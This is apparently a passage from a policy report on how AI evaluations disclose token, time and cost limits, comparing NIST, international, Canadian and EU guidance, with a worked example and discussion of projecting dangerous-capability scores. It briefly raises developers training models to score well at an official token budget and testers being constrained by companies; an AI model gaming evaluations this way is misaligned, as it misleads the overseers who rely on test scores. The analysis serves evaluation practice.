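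The US guidance deals more directly with agents. In January 2026 the US center released NIST AI 800-2, a draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes as voluntary and preliminary. The draft covers agents as well as models that answer single questions. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a group that wants independent certification of AI agents, praises the draft's treatment of token, time and cost budgets and of stopping conditions for open-ended tasks.

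The NIST draft deals with setting a budget carefully and publishing it in separate places. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one part emphasizes documenting a test's settings, and another covers sharing evaluation details and data. The second part recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual tasks and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. An evaluator who followed all of this would probably publish the limits, and readers could use the transcripts to count how many runs a limit had stopped.

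The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers argue that two agents with the same score can fail in different ways. One may fail the same tasks every time, which its users can plan around, while the other fails different tasks on each attempt.

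AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The comment period closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST's list of the center's updates showed no final version in early December. The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has moved on to other subjects. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a November draft on uplift studies, which measure how much AI improves people's performance on a task. The center also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It offers voluntary advice for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks. The advice covers preventing and handling incidents in which agents break their rules, and has little bearing on how to report a score.

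In separate advice on agent evaluations, NIST recommends sharing either transcripts or information about the configuration and the review process. The configuration would normally show the limits, but readers would need the transcripts, or a count based on them, to learn how often runs reached those limits.

Reuel and colleagues designed their Evaluation Cards as database records, with separate fields for each test's settings, including the maximum number of tokens, whether reasoning was on, and, for agent benchmarks, the limits on the evaluation. The maximum-token field comes from the settings for generating a reply, so it normally applies to a single call. An agent with 32,000 in that field could still use 20 million tokens over a whole run.

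Evaluators do not have to fill in every field of the cards, which Reuel and colleagues call a "permissive reporting standard." Their system flags missing settings so that readers can see the gaps. The cards do not cover decisions about the testing process, such as commitments made beforehand or changes made partway through. Reuel and colleagues leave those to other records such as preregistrations, in which researchers set out their plans before they collect data. A card might therefore give the final token limit without showing that the evaluator had raised it halfway through.

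### Guidance that covers limits only in general terms

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its best practice for automated evaluations in July 2026. The document built on a list of agreed practices and open questions announced that February in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). In the July document, the network tells evaluators to report reasoning effort alongside their results. It also warns that the number of attempts affects a pass@k score, and asks evaluators to document how many times they ran each task.

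The document has no equivalent instruction for token, turn, cost or time limits. It asks evaluators to keep full logs and record "all relevant protocol settings", which would include these limits, but recorded settings are not necessarily reported to readers. It mentions the effect of larger token budgets only briefly, describes it as more relevant to agents, and refers readers to AISI's work on cyber tasks.

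Agent evaluations, where limits matter most, are outside the international document's scope. The Network says many of the document's practices apply to them anyway. For the rest, it refers evaluators to other guidance, including an example protocol from METR and AI 800-2, a US draft that NIST seems not to have finished.

Canada's innovation department (ISED) takes a broader approach in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for a series by members of the Network. The post proposes that evaluators disclose at least five things: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations of the results, and any conflicts of interest. The settings include anything that could "modulate evaluation results", and evaluators should give enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use.

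A token limit clearly meets that description, since AISI's cyber results changed greatly with the token budget. But the post's examples are temperature and prompts, which are familiar from single-question tests. An evaluator who treated them as a checklist would report both and leave out the token limit. The habits that Gringras and Salahshoor found in academic papers make this a realistic risk.

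ISED also mentions a template from the US center for evaluation reports, but does not describe its fields. ISED supports templates as long as they are flexible, because overly rigid ones could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. It would also let the level of detail vary with the risk and the audience, with some sensitive information going only to governments or developers.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) has more legal weight than the other documents. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of the most capable models. Appendix 3, as the Network notes, requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. It also commits signatories to give evaluation teams adequate compute budgets, including for sufficiently long runs, parallel runs and repeats,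 and mentions adjusting test-time compute to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities.

The EU code is the only one of these documents that covers in any detail whether budgets are large enough. Its reporting requirements are more general. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they conducted their evaluations and elicited the model's abilities, but the code doesn't list which limits to state. A description of elicitation that left out the token budget would arguably be incomplete, and the AI Office could ask for the budget. The public might still never see it, because the full report goes to the AI Office and companies may publish only a summary.

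### How the documents compare

| Guidance | Main subject | Limits named | Strength of the request | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Maximum time or tokens | Needed only for full compliance | Voluntary |
| AI 800-2, by NIST | Automated benchmarks, including agents | Token, time and cost budgets | Evaluators should document settings and share details | Voluntary draft |
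| Best practice, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Automated evaluations, excluding agents | None | Evaluators should report reasoning effort | Voluntary |
| Post on reporting, by ISED | All AI evaluations | None | Settings that affect results are part of a proposed minimum | Voluntary |
| Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues | Published benchmark results | Maximum tokens, plus a general field for agents | Optional, but the system flags missing settings | Voluntary |
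| EU Code of Practice | The most capable general-purpose models | None | Signatories describe evaluation and elicitation to the AI Office | Voluntary to sign, under a binding law |

An evaluator could satisfy the STREAM checklist, the Network's best practice and the examples in ISED's post without reporting any limit on a run. None of the three calls for reporting how many runs a limit stopped or what a token limit counted. The missing number of stopped runs is the more serious gap, because readers can't tell from the limit alone how many failures it caused.

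### An example of a full statement

The following statement describes an invented evaluation in which a model attempted 60 cybersecurity tasks. It includes everything needed for the calculations in earlier sections and would fill about half a page of a system card.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Result | 40% of runs succeeded |
| Token limit | 20 million per run. Counts all input (including cached input), output and reasoning by the tested model, but not the grader's tokens |
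| Time limit | 6 hours of clock time per run |
| Turn, message and cost limits | None |
| Limits on single steps | 32,000 output tokens per model call; 180 seconds per command |
| Reasoning effort | High |
| Context compaction | On. The model summarizes the conversation when it reaches 180,000 tokens, in a context window of 200,000 |
| Submissions and feedback | Up to three submissions per run. The model learns whether each one is correct. The first was correct in 31% of runs |
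| Runs per task | 5 |
| What the agent knew | The number of submissions, but not the token or time limit |
| Actual use per run | Median: 6.2 million tokens and 50 minutes. Maximum: 20 million tokens and 6 hours |
| Runs stopped by a limit | 87 of 300 (29%), all unsuccessful: 75 by the token limit and 12 by the time limit |
| Score at smaller budgets | 18% at 2.5 million tokens, 27% at 5 million, 34% at 10 million |

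A reader can work out from this table that higher token and time limits would put the score between 40% and 69%. The score rose by 6 points when the budget doubled from 10 million to 20 million tokens, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. The model was clearly still improving, so 40% is a lower bound, and a test with a larger budget would be worth the money.

### What readers lose without each item

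If evaluators don't report how many runs a limit stopped, the range is 40% to 100% instead of 40% to 69%. Reporting how many runs reached each limit is also useful. Only 75 runs reached the token limit, so raising that limit alone could not take the score above 65%.

The scores at smaller budgets show whether the model was still improving as its budget grew, and they allow comparisons with evaluations that used lower limits. Suppose one model scored 40% with a higher limit and 27% at 5 million tokens, while another scored 33% on the same tasks with a limit of 5 million tokens and an otherwise identical setup. The second model is 6 percentage points ahead at 5 million tokens, even though its final score is lower.

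If a report omitted the token limit, a careful reader could guess it from the maximum token use, but the rule for which tokens count is harder to guess. With compaction at 180,000 tokens, the invented agent from earlier sections would reach the limit after about 240 turns, or after 40,000 turns if the limit counted only output tokens. Someone who repeated the test under the wrong rule would therefore be running a very different evaluation.

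Writing "none" beside the turn, message and cost limits is useful because a blank could mean that a cap went unreported. If those entries had been blank and the score had stopped rising at 10 million tokens, readers couldn't have told a real plateau from the effect of an unreported turn limit.

Omitting the time limit from the statement has a smaller effect. Readers would not know why 12 runs ended, and someone who repeated the test without a time limit might get a score up to 4 points higher. A slower provider could lower the score, because runs would get less done in six hours.

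Limits on single steps cause some failures that a larger total budget wouldn't fix. A reader who isn't told that each command stops after 180 seconds might conclude that the model doesn't know how to run a ten-minute password search.

A business might use the model at low reasoning effort to save money. If the evaluator didn't disclose that it had used high effort, the business could expect a 40% success rate and get a quite different one. Researchers comparing this score with another for the same model also couldn't tell whether the effort setting explained any difference.

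Compaction determines whether an agent can reach the token limit. Without it, the hypothetical agent would fill the 200,000-token context window after 100 turns, having processed about 10 million tokens. If the scaffold stopped there, half the token budget would go unused. An evaluator who repeated the test without compaction might get a score closer to 34% and wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

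Leaving out the submission rule could reverse a comparison. A rival model that scored 36% with a single submission would trail the headline 40% by 4 points but lead the 31% for first submissions by 5. Feedback also matters, because a user who can't check the model's answers shouldn't expect to gain the extra 9 points from second and third attempts.

The number of runs per task affects how much confidence a reader can place in the score. A reader told only that there were 300 runs might assume 300 different tasks, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points. With 60 tasks and five runs each, the margin could be as large as 12 points if all five runs of a task nearly always had the same result. A 7-point lead over another model might then be due to the choice of tasks.

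Readers also need to know whether the agent could see its limits, because an agent that sees them may pace its work to fit. This agent couldn't see its token or time limit, so pacing is unlikely to have distorted its 27% result at 5 million tokens.

Actual use matters mainly to people who plan to pay for similar work. If they know only the limit, they might budget for 20 million tokens per run, more than three times the median. The median is also a poor basis for a budget, because the 75 runs that reached the token limit used 1.5 billion tokens in total. The mean would be better for estimating a total bill, along with separate figures for input, cached input and output tokens.

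A launch announcement rarely has room for a table this long, but one sentence can cover the most important items: the model succeeded in 40% of runs on 60 tasks, with five runs per task, high reasoning effort, up to three submissions with feedback and a limit of 20 million total tokens, and 29% of runs reached a token or time limit. Without the smaller-budget scores, readers couldn't tell that the model was still improving, but they could work out the range of 40% to 69%.

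## The case for disclosing limits and the objections to it

In March 2026, AISI and Irregular called for openness about the limits on evaluations, including token counts, turn limits, cost caps and time constraints. Readers could then tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test stopped it too soon. AISI and Irregular made the request in one paragraph of a post about cyber results, writing only that transparency "would help".

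Two broader requests followed in June. McFadyen and colleagues asked evaluators to report scores over a range of budgets and to justify their submission rules, feedback and use of compute based on the situation the test represents. Noam Brown's essay also favored reporting the budget. In a conference talk, Brown also proposed updating preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". In these documents, developers set out the safeguards they will apply once a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability.

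The argument for disclosure comes down to four claims:

1. A model's score depends on the limits.
2. Readers can't find out the limits elsewhere.
3. Knowing the limits changes what a reader should conclude.
4. Publishing them costs evaluators little.

If any of the first three claims is false, publishing limits doesn't help readers. Even if all three are true, publishing may not be worthwhile if it is expensive or dangerous.

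### Some benchmarks barely respond to the budget

Raising the budget far above its usual level added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, and nearly doubling it on SWE-Bench Pro also added only 0.3 points. An evaluator who runs only benchmarks like these could reasonably argue that there is no need to disclose the limit.

One answer is that scores are flat only over a certain range of budgets. SWE-Bench Pro scores hardly change above 16 million tokens, but below 10 million they rise a lot as the budget grows. A reader who doesn't know the limit can't tell which range a score comes from.

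Budget can also start to affect a benchmark's scores when better models arrive. In early 2025, an evaluator could have left token limits out of a report on cyber tasks with little harm, because extra budget rarely changed the results. AISI and Irregular then found that models from November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget. An evaluator still leaving out the limits at the end of the year would have been publishing misleading scores.

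The objection does hold for tests of short questions where no reply came near the cap. The exact cap does not matter in that case, but readers still need a sentence saying that no reply reached it.

### Benchmark defaults are already public

Many benchmarks come with standard limits, and a developer might see no point in repeating them. Omitting them is reasonable if the developer states that it used the standard settings and names the version, because readers can then look up the limits in a public document.

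If a report doesn't state its limits, readers can't safely assume that it used the defaults, because evaluators often depart from them. The SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard allows up to five times as many turns as the original paper did, and Epoch AI raised its own FrontierMath limit tenfold within a year. A reader who assumes the default will sometimes be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and won't be able to tell from the report.

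Tests of the most worrying capabilities often have no public default limit. AISI's cyber tasks and OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks are private, so outsiders can't look up the usual limits or rerun the tests to find out.

### A bare limit leaves much unexplained

Reporting a limit doesn't show whether it affected the score. This is the best objection to the March proposal, under which evaluators would report the limits but not how many runs those limits stopped. Publishing both would answer this objection, and the count comes from the same logs.

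Even a limit reported without further detail can rule out some conclusions. AISI found that completing The Last Ones took at least 30 million tokens, so a new model's failure under a limit of 10 million tokens is almost no evidence about what it could do with more.

Scaffolds may affect scores as much as limits do. McFadyen and colleagues used a single general-purpose scaffold, and acknowledge that specially built ones can substantially change a model's results on the same benchmark. In a small pilot, they had a language model choose the best of several submissions. On some benchmarks, this recovered much of what models lost when only their first or last submission counted. An evaluator could therefore get a very different score from the same model without changing the token limit. However, METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds and two commercial ones.

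This is a good reason to describe the scaffold too, but it hardly justifies leaving out the limits. The limits fit on one line, whereas a complete description of a scaffold may require publishing its code.

A stated limit can also make readers overconfident, a risk that the published calls for disclosure don't address. Two reports that both give a limit of 10 million tokens look comparable, even if one counts all tokens and the other only output. Readers might have been more careful if neither report had given a limit. Stating what the limit counts removes most of this risk, and adding the word "total" or "output" is often enough.

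### Commercial secrets and help for attackers

Publishing limits takes very little work, because testing software such as Inspect already records them. The more serious concern is that the figures could reveal something to competitors or to people who want to misuse the model.

A developer could well object to disclosure on grounds of commercial secrecy, although ISED, Canada's innovation department, doesn't list this among its reasons for withholding information and AISI's posts don't discuss it. Average token use on an unreleased model would give rivals a hint of how efficient the model is and what it costs to run. The objection is much weaker after release, since any customer who pays by the token can count them. The limit itself reveals even less than average use does, because the evaluator chose it.

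Disclosure is harder when a developer runs many copies of a model behind a single answer, because the number of copies may be a trade secret. The developer could instead state the budget as a multiple of the ordinary mode's budget, or give the exact figure in confidence to a government evaluator.

To address misuse, ISED proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are as open as possible by default and decide deliberately what to withhold. It lists three kinds of material to consider withholding: datasets with safety-critical contents, insights from adversarial testing that could help malicious actors, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. A token limit is none of these, but ISED also advises evaluators to leave out of public reports any feature of the test protocol that could help someone misuse a model, and a limit is part of the protocol.

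An attacker who reads that a model broke into a network in three of ten attempts, given 100 million tokens per attempt, learns roughly how much to spend. That helps somewhat, but the attacker could learn the same thing by trying. The prompts that got past the model's refusals, or the tools that made the attack work, would be far more useful. Costs for individual tasks fall between these in usefulness, because they could show which kinds of attack have become cheap.

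ISED distinguishes three audiences. It doesn't discuss limits, so the last column below is one way to apply its principle to them.

| Audience | ISED's approach | Information about limits that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Enough to understand the result, with little risk of misuse | All limits, the number of runs each one stopped, and the overall score curve |
| Trusted bodies, such as governments | More sensitive details, under controls | Curves and costs for each dangerous task |
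| The developer | Detailed findings, including vulnerabilities | Transcripts of the runs that succeeded and the runs that a limit stopped |

ISED also wants the level of disclosure to reflect the risk. When a test concerns weapons or cyberattacks, the public has the most reason to ask about its limits, but evaluators also have the most reason to be careful about what they disclose. Reporting limits separately from task details resolves most of this conflict. An evaluator can state that each run was allowed 20 million tokens and that 29% of runs hit a limit without revealing any test questions.

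Outside evaluators may also stay quiet about limits to avoid upsetting the companies that give them access, though this is an inference and nobody has documented a case. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Some testers said they had only days to study a model before its release, where they used to have weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage cap. Reporting that these restrictions cut short, say, a third of the runs would help readers but would be unwelcome to the company. Requiring every report to state its limits would help, because an evaluator who did so would not be singling out any company.

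### Stating the limit, publishing a curve or fixing the budget

People who agree that limits matter disagree about whether evaluators should state whatever limit they used, publish scores at many budgets, or all adopt the same budget.

Stating the limit requires no extra runs, and it leaves evaluators free to choose one that suits their purpose and budget. But a reader who learns that two models had different limits still can't tell which would have scored higher under equal limits.

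A score curve solves this problem if the budgets overlap, and AISI recommends publishing one, especially if the score may still be rising. The part of the curve below the limit takes almost no extra compute because it comes from the same runs. Even if agents pace themselves and the evaluator needs separate short runs, adding a 2-million-token run and a 10-million-token run for each 50-million-token run would use at most 12 million more tokens.

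The highest token limits on the curve cost the most to test. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five runs on each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite would cost about $3,600 per model. Raising the limit to 1 billion tokens could increase that to as much as $71,000, or 20 times the cost, though the total would be lower if many runs ended early.

These sums are small for a large developer but not for a university group, and time is also a constraint. If an outside evaluator's connection to the model handles 2 million tokens a minute, the 355 runs would take up to 7.4 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and up to six days with a limit of 50 million. An evaluator with a week before release could finish the longer test only if nothing went wrong. According to Axios, some evaluators want third-party testing to begin while a model is still in training,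 which would leave more time for long runs.

Curves are also easy to misread because they usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step to the right multiplies the budget by ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people got excited about OpenAI's early charts of this kind because they misread them. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress even though each step costs ten times as much as the one before. If the step from 1 million to 10 million tokens costs an extra $2 per run, the step from 10 million to 100 million costs an extra $20. Printing the approximate cost beside each budget would make the rising cost obvious.

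A common budget would make scores easiest to compare and keep costs predictable. But it would understate the abilities of the newest models most, since these often gain more from larger budgets. Evaluators would also need to agree on a unit and a scaffold, and revise the budget regularly. Advocates of matched budgets don't discuss another likely problem: developers could train models to do well at exactly the official number of tokens, which would improve their scores more than their ability at other budgets.

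A single budget also suits some tasks much better than others. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes two reasons why AI systems cost more to run than they used to. They now complete larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, and they may spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. An evaluation could account for this by setting each task's budget at a fixed share of the human cost. At 10%, an agent would get $10 for a task that a person would charge $100 to do, and $200 for a $2,000 task. This would keep the limit from being tightest for long tasks, though the estimates of human cost would introduce errors.

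The three remedies can be combined. McFadyen and colleagues join the second and third by recommending matched budgets over a large shared range. Evaluators could agree on a few standard points, such as 1, 10 and 50 million total tokens, and publish the score at every point they can afford. A small group might stop at 10 million and a government institute might continue to 100 million, but their curves would still overlap. Each evaluator would still need to state its limit to show where its curve ends.

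### Decisions about dangerous capabilities

Disclosing limits matters most when a developer or government uses a score to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. Suppose the safeguards apply from a success rate of 20%. If the model's score rises evenly with the logarithm of the budget, it reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. Based on AISI's average costs, a run with that limit would cost between $3 and $10. The decision about safeguards would then depend on a few dollars per run, and readers would not know this if the report omitted the limit.

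Whether retries help depends on how a model's successes are spread across tasks. If the 5% chance applied equally to every task, an attacker who made 25 attempts of 2 million tokens at one target would have a 72% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 30% for a single run with the same 50 million tokens. But if the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, retries make no difference. Both cases produce the same average score, so readers can't tell them apart from the average, even when the limit is reported beside it. AISI now reports how many tasks a model can solve, and how reliably, at each budget.

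Brown's June essay used the example of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini 3 that puts far more computation into each answer. Such a mode is a problem for safety tests because the extra ability comes from the budget, and the developer may already have tested the underlying model. If those tests covered only ordinary use, their results are weak evidence about the new mode. Testing at high budgets only after the developer launches such a mode may also be too late, since a customer could get some of the same benefit by running the ordinary model many times and choosing the best answer.

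An attacker can also spend $3,600 on a single target, while an evaluator has to spread that sum over 71 tasks and several attempts at each. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes a similar point about stolen models. A thief who wants to run a stolen model on a large scale still has to pay for all the inference, which makes the theft less attractive. But someone who wants only a few answers about chemical or biological weapons can use a large budget to get the necessary performance from a weaker model.

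In an earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord imagines someone using 100,000 times the normal inference compute on a small number of important tasks. Scaled up from AISI's average run, that would cost about $1 million, which some governments and criminal groups could afford. No evaluator is likely to test every task at that level. The attacker might not gain much, however, because performance may level off long before then. Ord considered such plateaus the main limit on this strategy, but noted that developers were quickly finding ways past them. OpenAI's o3, for example, had made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

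As prices fall, more people can afford large budgets. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index of AI ability has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $14 in a year. The estimate is very uncertain. A weighted average of the same data gives a factor of 32,000 a year, which drops to 27 when one group of results, distorted by OpenAI's expensive o1, is excluded. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, so the same $1,000 result would cost between about $1 and $111 a year from now.

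These figures are for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so the price of any particular model may fall much more slowly. They also come from a general index, and long hacking runs may follow a different trend. Still, they suggest that a safety test run at a budget typical of today's users will soon be out of date.

High budgets can also exaggerate a danger. A model that breaks into a test network after 50 million tokens and dozens of failed attempts might have alerted a real defender long before it succeeded. Skeptical and worried readers both need the limits and the submission rules to judge how closely the test resembles a real attack.

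### Projecting from cheap runs

If large budgets are too expensive to test, evaluators could try to estimate the results from tests with smaller budgets. AISI is developing ways to do this, but still lists whether it can work as an open question. McFadyen and colleagues cite a May 2026 article by Tommaso Cerruti that makes the same proposal in its title, *Safety evals should project test-time compute*.

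The simplest method is to fit a line to the scores from affordable runs and extend it. Suppose a model scores 10% at 1 million tokens, 18% at 4 million and 26% at 16 million. It gains 4 points with each doubling, so extending the line gives about 33% at 50 million tokens and 50% at 1 billion. A small error in the slope matters more the further the line is extended. If the true gain is 3 or 5 points per doubling, the score at 1 billion tokens would be 44% or 56%. The evaluator could check the line with a few runs at 50 million tokens before relying on the figure for 1 billion.

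This method can fail if the curve flattens just past the last test, or if it rises suddenly when harder tasks come within reach. With a limit of 10 million tokens, no model would have completed The Last Ones, and extrapolating from those zero scores would have predicted more zeros at higher limits. Scoring partial progress helps, since a model that completes 15 of the attack's 32 steps is clearly closer to success than one that completes two. But the remaining steps may be harder.

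A deeper reason for caution is Tillman's idea that a model's gains may shrink or stop beyond the compute it used per task in training. Tillman calls that amount *N* and defines it so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. If *f* is the curve fitted to budgets below *N*, then the score at a larger budget *b* is

*f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*b*) − *f*(*N*)].

*p* is the share of the predicted gain that the model achieves. Suppose a model scores 30% at *N*, and the earlier trend predicts 50% at 100 times *N*. If *p* is 1, the trend continues and the model scores 50%. It scores 40% if *p* is 0.5 and stays at 30% if *p* is 0. Tillman expects *p* to fall as budgets move further beyond *N*. *p* is probably higher in mathematics and hacking, where a model can easily recognize partial progress.

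An outside evaluator usually knows neither *N* nor *p*. If every run the evaluator can afford falls below *N*, the runs give no information about *p*, however many there are. This is one reason Tillman thinks the ability to improve beyond *N* makes dangerous-capability tests much harder. A projection may also be too low. Tillman expects better management of long contexts and larger teams of agents to raise both *p* and the budget at which improvement stops. Some of these advances could arrive after the model's release, so the original tests would not have covered them.

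Ord's February 2025 essay offers a different kind of projection, which converts inference compute into training compute. Regulators often use training compute as a rough sign of how dangerous a model might be, and measure it in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ord's rule of thumb is

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

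Under this rule, giving a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP 10,000 times the usual inference compute, or four orders of magnitude more, is equivalent to adding 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training compute. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, although its training compute was well below the EU's threshold.

Data from Ruiloba Portilla broadly support the exchange rate but not such a large extrapolation. On GPQA Diamond, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the other models reached with 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a ratio of about 14 is closer to 1.2. By either figure, ten times the inference is worth somewhat less than ten times the training. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the plateaus in the same data slightly undermine Ord's worry, though they provide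 little evidence about long agent tasks. Ord also mentions that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

The conversion is of limited use to evaluators anyway, because it estimates general ability, while decisions about safeguards usually concern a specific ability, such as whether a model can help build a weapon. Including inference in the legal threshold would also be awkward because, as Ord points out in his February essay, the rule would then depend partly on how people use the model. If training compute becomes a less reliable guide to danger, regulators will have to rely more on direct tests and on knowing the budgets used in them.

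Projected scores need more disclosure than measured ones. To check a projection, a reader needs the score at each tested budget, the number of runs and the formula for the fitted line. Developers could make projections more reliable by telling evaluators, in confidence if necessary, roughly how much compute the model used per task in training. An evaluator who knew this figure was about 5 million tokens could do a few expensive runs at 10 and 50 million tokens to see whether the trend continues.
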